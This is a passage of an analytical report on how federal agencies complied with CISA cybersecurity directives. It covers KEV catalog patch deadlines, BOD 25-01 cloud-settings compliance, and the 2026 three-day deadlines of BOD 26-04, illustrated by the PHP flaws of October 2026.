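In June 2025, GAO surveyed 23 large civilian agencies about CDM. Officials at 22 said the program had helped reduce their exposure to attack, but officials at seven said data errors had forced them to correct their security reports manually. The same CDM dashboards carried reports on flaws listed in the catalog, so a government-wide compliance rate based on them might also have been inaccurate.

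More recent figures cover critical infrastructure operators, which were not required to meet CISA's due dates. Over two years, the time they took to fix listed flaws fell by 50 percent for critical flaws and 25 percent for high-severity ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* that operators were still missing CISA's recommended deadlines in the data for a later CISA review.

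### Does the catalog list flaws too late?

CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it or tried to, so an agency that meets every deadline may still patch after the first attacks. The agency remains exposed while CISA finds reliable evidence and lists the flaw, and then until the agency fixes it, but the deadlines limit only the time the agency takes.

According to figures CISA published with the directive, attackers use 42 percent of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, 50 percent within two days and 75 percent within 28 days. Hardly any patching rule would be fast enough for the half that attackers use within two days. An agency that patched every flaw within two days would be ahead of attackers on the other half, while an agency that waited for the catalog would not start until after the first attack. The figures date from 2021, and attackers have become faster since then.

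Many flaws have also been public for a long time before CISA lists them. In Edwards's sample, flaws with a three-week deadline were typically about ten months old when CISA added them. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* reports that 39 percent of the flaws added in 2025 had CVE numbers from 2024 or earlier, although a flaw numbered in December 2024 could have been only weeks old when it was added. Attackers may have taken months to start using some flaws, and CISA may have taken months to learn that others were being exploited. The ages don't show which was more common. Either way, an agency with a good routine for installing updates would have fixed most of these flaws before they entered the catalog.

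CISA responds in part that it moves quickly, updating the catalog within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation. That doesn't help if the evidence arrives late or if there is no remedy yet. But the first victim may not be a federal agency, so a listing can still come in time for most agencies to protect themselves. It is unclear how often this happens, because CISA has not published how many break-ins at agencies occurred before the flaw was listed and how many after.

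CISA also argues that the catalog is only a starting point. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that a focus on exploited flaws "isn't sufficient" but is "absolutely necessary". This is a persuasive case for fixing exploited flaws first, since more than 96 percent of known flaws had never been publicly exploited and agencies can't fix everything at once. It is less persuasive as a defense of giving agencies two or three weeks to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

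CISA wants software companies to ship fewer flaws in the longer term. It called the "patch faster" model "unsustainable" in response to Bitsight's study, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*. CISA's later review supports this view. Lagonsin reported that the review found 41.5 percent of the exploited flaws belonged to types that experts had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier, because developers could easily find and avoid them.

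In 2023, a ransomware group exploited previously unknown flaws in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and several federal agencies were among its victims. The catalog couldn't have prevented the first thefts, because it lists only known flaws. But Goldstein testified that the dashboards let CISA see within minutes how widely agencies used MOVEit. CISA could also see which agencies had updated it and press the others to do so. A few years earlier, he said, CISA would have had to ask each agency, probably by spreadsheet.

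## Cloud settings and the limits of enforcement: BOD 25-01

When an agency uses a cloud service such as Microsoft 365 for email and files, Microsoft maintains the software, but the agency chooses the settings that control who can log in, how they prove their identity and what they can share. Patching does not correct weak settings. On December 17, 2024, CISA (2024) issued BOD 25-01, which ordered agencies to bring these settings up to its security standards. The deadline was June 20, 2025, and 88 of 102 agencies missed it. In February 2026, 78 still did not comply. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that the DHS inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives.

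### From advice to an order

The standards come from Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA), a project that CISA set up after the SolarWinds attackers reached email in Microsoft's cloud. After a year of pilots and comments, CISA published seven baselines, which are lists of secure settings for Microsoft 365 products such as Teams. The baselines were voluntary at first. Federal News Network (2024) reported that CISA had finalized them a year before the directive, so agencies that followed the advice had about 18 months to prepare instead of six.

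CISA's *BOD 25-01* requires the settings that the baselines mark "shall" and leaves those marked "should" to each agency. The order applies to every "tenant", an organization's separate area within a cloud service, unless the agency uses it mainly for testing. A department whose bureaus run their own tenants therefore has to apply the required settings in each one.

| Deadline | Time allowed | Required step | Agencies that missed it |
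|---|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 | 66 days | List all tenants and their owners | 40 of 102 (39%) |
| April 25, 2025 | 129 days | Deploy CISA's assessment tools and start reporting | 53 of 102 (52%) |
| June 20, 2025 | 185 days | Put all mandatory settings in place | 88 of 102 (86%) |

The figures for the first two deadlines come from Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive Was Binding. The Compliance Was Optional* (2026), a blog post about the inspector general's report. The post also claims that most agencies missed every deadline, but its own figure for the first deadline contradicts this.

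The directive covers only products for which CISA has finished a baseline. In December 2024 that meant only Microsoft 365, although CISA expected to add Google Workspace in early 2025. A baseline automatically drops out of the directive if CISA does not update it within a year. This rule spares agencies from following outdated guidance, but their obligation could also lapse because CISA fell behind on updates.

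### How CISA checks the settings

ScubaGear, CISA's tool for Microsoft 365, compares a tenant's settings with the baselines and produces a color-coded report. According to CISA's *BOD 25-01* implementation guidance, green means that a setting passes, red that a mandatory one is missing, and yellow that a recommended one is missing. Gray means that the tool cannot read the setting through Microsoft's interface, so someone has to check it manually.

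CISA prefers to run the tool itself through ScubaConnect, a service to which an agency grants access. An agency can also automate its own scans and send CISA the results, or upload them by hand every quarter. ScubaConnect is a better check than any CISA had for the firewalls in BOD 16-02, because CISA collects the evidence directly. With quarterly uploads, a setting changed the day after one report could stay wrong for three months before CISA found out.

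ScubaGear can also report a failure when an agency has done nothing wrong. Agencies often keep "break glass" accounts, which they exempt from some login rules so that administrators can still get in during an emergency. The tool may report a failure unless the agency lists these accounts in the tool's configuration file.

BOD 25-01 lets the official responsible for a system accept the risk of leaving out a mandatory setting when operations require it. The agency records its reason, and ScubaGear marks the setting "omitted". CISA was stricter under BOD 22-01. It told the IRS's auditors that accepting the risk of an unpatched flaw did not count as compliance.

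### What 86 percent means

The inspector general counted an agency as noncompliant if it had not put all the mandatory settings in place. Very few agencies passed the same kind of strict test under BOD 18-01, even though most of their domains met each requirement. Press accounts of the report do not give the number of settings the failing agencies lacked, and it cannot be inferred from the total of 88.

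If there were 50 mandatory settings and every agency had an independent 96 percent chance of getting each one right, about 13 percent of agencies would have a perfect score, close to the 14 percent that did in June 2025. But the share would also be 14 percent if 14 agencies had implemented every setting and the other 88 had implemented half.

Examples in the inspector general's report suggest that at least some gaps were serious. Agencies had failed to block outdated login methods, to require multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), or to adopt a policy protecting sensitive personal data. Outdated login methods often accept a password alone, so an attacker with a stolen password can use them to get around multifactor authentication. An agency with 49 of 50 settings in place could still be easy to break into if the missing setting was the one that blocks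 outdated login methods.

The press accounts do not say whether the inspector general counted approved exceptions as failures. If so, some of the 88 agencies were following the directive. It is also unclear how the inspector general classified agencies that had not yet run ScubaGear, some of which may have had good settings but no report to prove it.

That second problem can explain only part of the result. By the April deadline, 49 agencies had deployed the tools, and at most 14 of them had all the settings in place by June. At least 35 agencies therefore had a tool that could detect what was wrong, but eight weeks later they either had not fixed everything or had relied on exceptions that the inspector general did not accept.

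The inspector general wrote that compliance "had not improved" by February 2026, but figures in the same report show that the number of compliant agencies rose from 14 to 24 in about eight months. At that pace, the other 78 would need about five more years. The true rate may be better or worse, because an agency that went from 20 missing settings to one would still be counted as noncompliant. CISA can also add mandatory settings after issuing the directive, so the February test may have been harder than the one in June.

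Bureaucracy Times concluded that compliance had "reached its ceiling". Two measurements cannot establish that, particularly when the second was higher than the first.

### Possible reasons for the delay

Neither press account reports the reasons agencies gave. Lack of help from CISA is an unlikely reason for most of them, because CISA held more than 80 outreach events with over 1,000 participants and guided 17 agencies through the work individually. It would be useful to know how many of those 17 were among the 14 that finished on time, since a high share would suggest that hands-on help works better than another reminder.

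Cost is a more plausible obstacle, because ScubaGear assumes that an agency has one of Microsoft's standard enterprise licenses, and some settings require an add-on. But CISA told agencies they did not have to buy more licenses. They could use an equivalent product from another company or record an exception with a reason. A missing license therefore should not have made an agency noncompliant, unless the inspector general disregarded exceptions.

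The agencies' own procedures may have delayed the second step. CISA acknowledged that an agency might have to authorize ScubaGear internally before running it on its network, and 129 days may be a short time for a slow approval process. Agencies could avoid this authorization by using ScubaConnect, which runs on CISA's systems, but an administrator still had to approve its access to the agency's tenant.

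Agencies had less excuse for falling short on the first step, listing their tenants, because they mainly had to enter each tenant's name, identification number and owner in an online form. But a large department would have had to ask all its bureaus, and some may have opened accounts that headquarters did not know about. CISA's advice on managing cloud assets was also incomplete, and GAO recommended in its review of the CDM monitoring program that CISA issue updated guidance.

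Changing the settings can break old applications. One that logs in with only a password, for example, will stop working once the agency blocks outdated login methods. A careful administrator would look for such applications first, as agencies had to do with email senders under BOD 18-01. That search would justify some delay, but it is a weak explanation for settings still missing in February 2026, about two years after CISA published them.

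### A duty without a penalty

FISMA requires agencies to comply with directives but sets no penalty for those that do not. The inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation". CISA officials had long accepted this limit. Manfra, its former cybersecurity chief, told FCW that CISA was "not going to kick some federal agency off the Internet".

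The omission was deliberate. Ari Schwartz, who worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council when Congress was writing the legislation, told FCW that policymakers had considered punishments and decided that most would be counterproductive. Gabriel Taran, a DHS lawyer, said that some agencies did not trust DHS to give them orders or did not think one department should direct the others.

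The inspector general was right about the law, but the lack of a penalty cannot by itself explain why 86 percent of agencies missed the deadline. CISA had no more power in December 2020, when every agency that reported running the compromised SolarWinds software took it offline within three days. Penalties might matter more for a directive like BOD 25-01, where no attack is under way to make agency leaders treat the work as urgent.

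An enforcer also needs enough staff to find violations. BOD 18-02 required DHS to assess agencies' most important systems, but GAO found that DHS completed only 61 of 142 required assessments in fiscal year 2018 and 73 of 142 in 2019. Automated tools have made staffing less of a problem for cloud settings. If an agency uses ScubaConnect, CISA can see which mandatory settings are missing, but it still has to ask the agency to change them.

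### Budgets, Congress and publicity

CISA can report a noncompliant agency to OMB, record the failure in the yearly FISMA security metrics, and meet with the agency's chief information security officer. BOD 25-01 also required CISA to send a status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director within a year. All these steps depend on someone with more authority deciding to act.

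Schwartz called OMB's power over budgets the "biggest hammer" but thought using it would often backfire, because an agency already struggling to secure its systems would have even less money to do so. Giving such agencies extra money could instead reward them for missing deadlines. Schwartz's objection to cuts is strongest where the work is expensive, as with replacing old firewalls, and weaker for cloud settings that an agency can change under its existing licenses. The article gives no example of OMB cutting a budget over a directive.

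OMB can also question an agency through CyberStat, a review program for which CISA does much of the technical work. In 2020, DHS told GAO that it wanted these reviews to test agencies' claims of compliance and identify where agencies needed help, according to FCW.

Schwartz had more faith in Congress and publicity. He argued that officials who do not normally deal with cybersecurity pay far more attention when Congress calls them in to explain a failure than when DHS sends them instructions. Manfra had noticed a similar effect inside agencies, where a security officer could use a directive and CISA's progress reports to ask the agency's leaders for support.

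Some evidence suggests that outside pressure of this sort works. The Interior Department, for example, repaired the websites on GSA's public dashboard. Pressure from within a department can work even faster. When the Treasury asked the IRS, one of its bureaus, to disconnect vulnerable machines, the IRS isolated nearly all of them within days. The Treasury has direct authority over the IRS that CISA does not have over any department.

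Public pressure is harder to use for cloud settings than it was for email. Anyone can look up a domain's DMARC policy, so a list of agencies without one gave attackers little new information. But outsiders cannot see most of a cloud tenant's settings, and a public list of agencies without multifactor authentication would show attackers where to try stolen passwords. CISA could avoid much of this risk by publishing agencies' overall scores without naming the missing settings, or by giving the details only to congressional committees.

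### Proposals for stronger powers

The inspector general's report made no recommendations, according to Bureaucracy Times, though it identified a gap in CISA's authority. CISA could not close that gap itself, because its power over other agencies comes from Congress. The inspector general said CISA did not respond to the report, and CISA did not immediately answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

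The idea of changing the law dates back to at least 2019, when a staff member of the House Homeland Security Committee told FCW that GAO's audit, then under way, might lay the groundwork for updating the directive powers. The staff member expected any bill to face disputes over committee jurisdiction. Schwartz doubted that a new law was the answer and considered congressional oversight "far more important".

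In October 2026, a coalition of outside experts urged CISA to issue a directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves, according to Starks (2026) in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*. Hackers had targeted such systems in the water sector that summer. But government auditors say that agencies have not met existing security requirements for this equipment. A new directive could add deadlines and regular reporting, which would help if agencies had neglected the work because nobody was checking. It would do less for agencies that lack the money or staff.

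CISA's October 2026 update to ScubaGear changed how the tool retrieves Microsoft 365 settings, which CISA says makes the checks faster (Zorz, 2026, *CISA updates ScubaGear and ScubaGoggles, and says Microsoft 365 checks get faster*). Faster checks are most useful to agencies that have many tenants or make frequent changes. They are unlikely to help much at the 35 or more agencies that had the tool before the June 2025 deadline and still missed it.

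## The three-day deadline of 2026: BOD 26-04

BOD 26-04, which CISA issued on June 10, 2026, gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and lets them leave the least dangerous ones until a machine's next major upgrade. Agencies must follow the new deadlines in full from December 7, 2026, but CISA set three-day due dates in the KEV catalog before then. In October, it gave agencies three days to fix two flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use.

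### Why CISA shortened the deadlines

CISA's main reason for the three-day deadline was AI. AI services can help attackers find and exploit flaws, according to the announcement in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in large numbers. He called the directive "an initial step" against the newest AI models, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*.

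CISA also linked the directive to a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for faster cyber defense of civilian federal systems. Reuters had reported in May that officials were considering a three-day deadline, so the deadline probably did not originate with that order. Agencies had also asked CISA to rank the flaws in the catalog by urgency.

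A case from 2026 shows how little time defenders can have. On February 10, code for attacking BeyondTrust's remote-access product appeared online. Scanning for vulnerable systems surged within 24 hours, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Urges Immediate BeyondTrust Update to Patch RCE Vulnerability*. A single internet address accounted for about 86 percent of the scanning, so one group may have caused most of the surge. Scanning is also only the first step of an attack.

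The second case, a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, is stronger evidence. Sentry controls mobile devices' access to an organization's internal systems. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security problems, reported 19 vulnerable Sentry systems on the day researchers published code for exploiting the flaw. Two already had a backdoor, according to SC Media.

Neither case shows that AI made the attackers faster. Exploit code was public in both, so attackers may not have needed AI to write their own. In *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, DePinto and Wang write that flaws that once took skilled hackers weeks or months to exploit now take hours or minutes. They give no data for this, and they work in product marketing at Datadog, which sells tools for deciding what to patch. The directive's warning about AI is more cautious.

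CISA also had evidence that defenders were slowing down. Its blog post on the directive cited Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

These figures cover organizations in general, so they don't show how federal agencies were doing. The word "fully" also suggests that a flaw counts as fixed only when every affected machine is fixed, as in Bitsight's study. Verizon sells security services and Tenable sells vulnerability scanners, so both companies benefit if customers believe they are falling behind.

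Before the directive, three-day deadlines were the exception. When runZero, which sells tools for finding devices on networks, wrote about BOD 26-04, 31 flaws in the catalog, about 2 percent, had a three-day deadline.

### Four questions and 16 combinations

Each deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions. A guide from a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, defines them:

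1. Is the machine publicly exposed, so that strangers can reach it over the internet or another public network?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
3. Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
4. Does the attack give total control of the vulnerable software, or reveal everything on the system? If not, the flaw counts as giving partial control.

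CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw that has a CVE number. Agencies must answer the first themselves, because the answer depends on the machine. CVSS severity scores, which set the deadlines under BOD 19-02, no longer affect them.

| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline if in KEV catalog | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus check for break-in | 3 days |
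| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus check for break-in | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus check for break-in | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

An agency has 3 days to address a flaw in the catalog if at least two of three conditions hold: the machine is exposed, the attack can be automated, and the attacker gains total control. Otherwise it has 14 days.

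For a flaw outside the catalog, the deadline depends mostly on whether the machine is exposed. On an exposed machine, the agency has 3 days to fix the flaw if the attack is automatable and gives total control, 14 days if only one of those is true, and 60 days if neither is. On any other machine, the agency has 60 days if the attack is automatable and can otherwise wait for the next upgrade.

Several summaries describe these rules incorrectly. Tenable writes that every flaw in the catalog that gives total control has a three-day deadline, but the directive gives agencies 14 days if the machine is not exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) says the three-day deadline covers exploited flaws on exposed machines. That leaves out two of the five three-day combinations, one for machines that are not exposed and one for flaws not in the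 catalog. CERT/CC's table and the copy DePinto and Wang published agree on all 16 combinations.

Agencies may also disagree about what counts as exposed. Suppose an agency's server has a public internet address, but a firewall admits only one trusted partner. The server is not exposed under CERT/CC's definition, because strangers can't reach it. Tenable's test counts it as exposed, because someone outside the agency's network can reach it. The difference could change a deadline from 60 days to 3. Automox, which sells patching software, says that in doubtful cases a machine counts as exposed if any detection method shows that outsiders can reach it.

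An agency's deadline for fixing a flaw may get shorter if CISA adds the flaw to the catalog, and longer if the agency takes the affected machine off the public internet. But if the flaw is automatable and gives an attacker total control, doing so gains time only while the flaw is outside the catalog. Once CISA lists it, the deadline is three days for every affected machine, presumably because an attacker already inside the network could use the flaw to spread.

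Satter reports that agencies can meet the three-day deadline by fixing a vulnerable system, disabling it or removing it from the internet. For the kind of flaw just described, removing the system from the internet is probably not enough, because the table sets the same deadline for machines that were never exposed.

### Two flaws from August

In August 2026, CISA added six flaws to the catalog in one day. It gave agencies three days to fix two of them and two weeks to fix the rest, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

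One of the three-day flaws was in NetScaler, which organizations use to give staff remote access to their networks. Many NetScaler systems face the internet, and the flaw let an attacker run code on one without logging in. The answer to all four questions was yes, so the table requires a fix within three days and a check for an earlier break-in.

A 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux component that manages user accounts, was among those with a two-week deadline. Attackers can use it only after they have some access to the machine, so they can't automate the whole attack. The table sets a 14-day deadline for such a flaw on an internal machine, whether it gives attackers total or partial control.

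On a public web server, the deadline for libuser depends on the fourth question. The agency would have 14 days if the flaw gave partial control but only 3 if it gave total control. Because the catalog has one due date per flaw while the table can produce different deadlines for different machines, an agency that looks only at the catalog could miss a shorter deadline on its exposed servers.

### Flaws that can wait

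CISA presented the directive as a way to save agencies work. According to Tenable, in a trial at one large civilian agency, only 1 percent of findings had a three-day deadline, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. An agency with 200,000 findings and the same mix would have to fix 2,000 of them in three days and could leave more than 120,000 until the next upgrade.

This relaxes the requirements less than it appears to. The flaws that can wait are outside the catalog and on machines that are not publicly exposed. Neither earlier directive set a deadline for them, because BOD 19-02 covered only internet-facing systems and BOD 22-01 covered only flaws in the catalog. BOD 26-04 reduces work on these flaws only for agencies whose own policies were stricter.

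The new directive also sets deadlines where there were none. An agency now has 60 days to fix an automatable flaw on an internal machine, even if nobody is known to have exploited it. This could matter a great deal if AI lets intruders move through a network faster, although 60 days is slow compared with the attacks that worry CISA.

Some deadlines for exposed machines became longer. Under BOD 19-02, agencies had 15 days to fix a flaw with a critical severity score. They now have 60 days if the flaw is outside the catalog, attackers can't automate the attack, and the flaw gives them only partial control. Other deadlines became shorter. Agencies had 30 days to fix a high-severity flaw, but now have 14 if it gives attackers total control or they can automate the attack, and 3 if both are true.

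The 1 percent figure describes one agency at one time. It is useful for planning routine work but much less useful when a serious flaw appears in a widely used program, because thousands of machines can then enter the three-day category at once.

### Checking for earlier break-ins

In three of the 16 combinations, agencies must also carry out "forensic triage," a quick search for signs that someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder. BOD 22-01 did not require this search.

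CISA's guidance recommends a schedule that starts when a flaw enters the catalog. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an article on a law firm's blog, lists the steps:

- Within 2 hours, decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team, and set up communications that do not rely on systems an intruder may control.
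- Between 2 and 24 hours, copy data that would disappear if the machine lost power, then install critical patches.
- Between 6 and 24 hours, start to contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder too early.
- Between 24 and 48 hours, look for unauthorized access, spread to other systems, hidden ways back in and stolen data.
- Between 48 and 72 hours, write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps.

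The order of these steps matters because installing a patch can restart a machine and erase evidence in its memory. An agency that patches first may lose the chance to find out whether attackers had already broken in. But copying the evidence takes time and trained staff, and the machine stays vulnerable until it is patched or disconnected.

The first step also requires someone on duty at all hours. CISA added the PHP flaws to the catalog on a Monday evening, so an agency would have had to start work that night to follow the schedule. The schedule is recommended practice, so an agency that takes five hours instead of two can still comply if it finishes within three days.

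The directive does not define forensic triage clearly, according to *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) by IANS Research, a security advisory company. The company expects most agencies to search their logs for known signs of an attack. That is much cheaper than a full investigation, but it will miss an intruder whose methods are new, and it can't work if the agency kept too few logs. Six agencies told GAO that they had too few logs after the SolarWinds attack.

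### The schedule up to December 7

CISA phased in the requirements over 180 days.

- **Immediately:** agencies had to update their vulnerability policies and automate their reports on catalog flaws to the CDM dashboard. They also had to stop blocking CISA's scanners.
- **By early August 2026:** they had to change their procedures so that they could meet the new deadlines.
- **By December 7, 2026:** they must follow the full table. They must also continuously identify and tag every machine that outsiders can reach.

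Agencies that do not report automatically to the dashboard must send CISA a list of reachable machines every seven days. Agencies must also confirm every quarter which internet addresses and domain names they expose, according to CISA's bulletin (2026).

Before the order to stop blocking scanners, many agencies had blocked the internet addresses from which CISA scans, according to IANS Research, which does not say how many did so or for how long. If the practice was common in earlier years, CISA's scans would have missed some flaws, and results under BOD 15-01 and BOD 19-02 may overstate how well agencies complied.

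The directive also covers federal data on contractors' systems and in cloud services. It binds only agencies, so they have to make their suppliers meet the deadlines, if necessary by changing their contracts. IANS Research considers this unusually burdensome for cloud services that FedRAMP has already vetted.

FedRAMP (2026) helped by making its new vulnerability rules mandatory for cloud suppliers from December 7, 2026, about six months earlier than planned. Its June 16 notice judged the monthly scans that most certified suppliers relied on to be insufficient. A supplier that isn't ready can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, if it follows a plan to correct the problem. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

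Cloud suppliers therefore face a penalty that agencies do not, because a supplier that loses its certification could lose federal business. But FedRAMP's rules let suppliers miss the deadlines for catalog flaws if they have valid technical reasons, so the penalty may rarely apply to a single late patch.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The new approach had an early test seven weeks before the full deadlines took effect. Two PHP flaws, together called "php2shell", let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They affected every PHP installation that served web requests, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026).

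| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 20 | News of the flaws causes worldwide alarm |
| Wednesday 21 | CISA urges everyone to install the fixed versions; it has seen no attacks |
| Thursday 22 | Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reports millions of attempted attacks |
| Sunday 25 | By now, several experts have found ways to exploit the flaws |
| Monday 26 | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalog |
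| Tuesday 27 | News of the first confirmed successful attack |
| Thursday 29 | Federal due date |

Most of these dates come from *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). The Cloudflare figure comes from *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Agencies had eight days from CISA's first alert to meet the three-day deadline, because CISA waited five days to list the flaws. The reason for the delay is not obvious. Attempted attacks are enough for a listing, CISA says it takes 24 hours to update the catalog, and Cloudflare had reported millions of attempts four days before the listing.

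One possible reason is that the early attempts failed. For most of the week, experts played down the risk of mass attacks because nobody had published a working exploit. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks, then withdrew the claims. CISA may have wanted better evidence before it ordered agencies to act, but it declined to answer Greig's questions about what it had seen.

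Better evidence soon followed when researchers at Perplexity caught an attacker running code on a honeypot, a decoy system that records what intruders do (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). An attack on a decoy proves that the method works, but not that anyone had used it on a real server. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear that day.

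If this was the first successful attack, agencies that patched in the first few days were ahead of the attackers, while those that waited for the catalog listing had little or no lead. For an agency willing to act without a deadline, CISA's general alert of October 21 was therefore at least as important as the listing.

The full table could have required agencies to act earlier. The flaws gave attackers total control, and many of the affected servers were exposed. If CISA had also judged the attack automatable, agencies would have had three days from detection to fix the flaws, even without a catalog listing. An agency that found a vulnerable server on October 21 would then have had to fix it by October 24 instead of October 29.

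But CERT/CC defines an "automatable" attack as one that hackers can carry out reliably by machine, and at first nobody had a reliable attack. CISA could reasonably have answered no, which would have given agencies 14 days, until November 4. FedRAMP's rules avoid this problem by making cloud suppliers assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless evidence shows otherwise. The same assumption would have given agencies the October 24 deadline, but it would also have put more flaws in the three-day category, including some that attackers never learn to exploit.

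As of October 27, it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP, according to Greig. Without that number, outsiders could not have worked out what share agencies had fixed. CISA told organizations to inventory their PHP systems, install the fix, and take offline any system they could not update immediately. It said a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, might help temporarily. Dozens of governments and businesses around the world took websites offline.

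The scanning company Censys counted 42 million PHP services worldwide and found that owners had patched more than 10 million of them, or about 24 percent, in the six days since October 21. If owners patched the same share of the remaining services each day, they would have fixed about 13 percent in the first three days and would need about 15 days to reach half. The pace probably slowed after that, because millions of sites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably can't update them. Few owners of PHP services had a legal deadline, so federal agencies may have been much faster.

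### Whether three days is realistic

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic." IANS Research says they are shorter than those of most companies with well-developed security programs. It also points out that the three days are calendar days. If CISA lists a flaw on the Friday before a holiday weekend, the deadline will arrive before most staff return to work.

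Past performance supports these doubts. The two-group model of repairs in 2016–17 implies that agencies fixed only about 30 percent of critical flaws within three days. To fix 90 percent in three days at a constant rate, they would have to close half of the remaining flaws every 22 hours, about five times the model's rate for even the easier group.

Agencies had 30 days at the time, so many had no reason to hurry and some could surely have gone faster. A closer comparison is Bitsight's finding that agencies met one-week deadlines for critical flaws in the catalog only about half the time, although the share of individual machines fixed on time was probably higher. Even so, agencies would be unlikely to do better with three days than with seven, unless they have since automated much of their patching.

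The lawyers at Wiley Rein also objected that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The second objection is only partly right, because the table sets a three-day deadline for the worst unlisted flaws on exposed machines. But agencies do not have to check for break-ins until CISA lists the flaw, and by then the evidence may be gone.

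The lack of a patch is a more serious problem for unlisted flaws than for listed ones, since CISA has normally added a flaw to the catalog only when there is a clear remedy. CISA treats installing the patch as the default and tells agencies to contact it about special cases where a patch would cause "severe difficulty", but Wiley Rein's account of the guidance does not mention any extension. An agency that neither installs a patch nor gets an extension has to disable or disconnect the system.

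More broadly, CISA answers that agencies can meet short deadlines for a few flaws if they stop spending time on the rest. Qualys, which sells automatic patching software, offers some support for this. It reports that most high-risk findings are on less critical devices, such as laptops and desktops, which agencies can patch automatically. But this helps least with the three-day deadline, because four of the five combinations that trigger it involve exposed machines, and most office computers are not exposed.

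runZero called a three-day turnaround across the government "a Herculean task" but considered it necessary because of AI. Other organizations may feel pressure to try it too. Butera recommended CISA's directives as best practice for everyone, according to AFCEA, a professional association. Wiley Rein worried that people would mistake a schedule for federal agencies for a standard that every company should meet.

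CISA said in its announcement that it would monitor compliance and assess agencies' progress. Agencies do not have to follow the full table until December 7, so earlier figures can show only how well they prepared and whether they met individual due dates in the catalog.

Later figures will depend on how accurately agencies tag their exposed machines. If an agency wrongly tags a web server as internal, it will give itself 60 days instead of 3 to fix an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control and is not yet in the catalog. It could then report an eight-week repair as on time. CISA's scans can catch some of these mistakes if the agency has stopped blocking the scans.

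## What made agencies fast or slow

Agencies acted fastest when they could finish a job on their own without breaking anything important. They took longest when they had to replace equipment, wait for a supplier or work out what a change would disrupt. The table covers the orders with published results. Its percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared between rows to judge which work was better.

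| Order | Action | Deadline | Unit counted | Done by the deadline | Time to near-completion | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 | Fix critical internet-facing flaws | 30 days | Flaws | 69% over four years | Unknown; yearly medians of 6–16 days | DHS scans |
| BOD 16-02 | Secure firewalls and routers | 45 days | Sampled agencies | 5 of 12 | 25 months | Agencies |
| BOD 17-01 | Remove Kaspersky software | 90 days to begin | Sampled agencies | 12 of 12 | 7 months | Agencies |
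| BOD 18-01 | Set DMARC to "reject" | 1 year | Domains | 50–74% | Unknown | Outside groups |
| BOD 18-01 | Meet every email and web rule | Up to 1 year | Agencies | 6 of 83 | Still 6 of 83 after 19 months | DHS scans |
| BOD 18-02 | Fix serious weaknesses in key systems | 30 days | Weaknesses | 18–30% | 38% still open in October 2019 | DHS found them; agencies reported repairs |
| BOD 19-02 | Fix critical and high-severity flaws | 15 or 30 days | Flaws | 59% in 2019, 75% in 2020 | Unknown | CISA scans |
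| ED 21-01 | Disconnect SolarWinds Orion | Immediately | Agencies that reported using it | All within 72 hours | 3 days, excluding the cleanup | Agencies |
| ED 21-02 | Patch or disconnect Exchange servers | 2 days to report | Servers | Unknown | "Vast majority" in a week | Agencies, with CISA reviewing |
| BOD 22-01 | Fix known exploited flaws | Usually 2–3 weeks | Critical one-week flaws, by organization | 54% | Unknown | Agencies' dashboards; the 54% is from outside scans |
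| BOD 25-01 | Apply secure cloud settings | 185 days | Agencies | 14 of 102 | 24 of 102 after 14 months | Inspector general |

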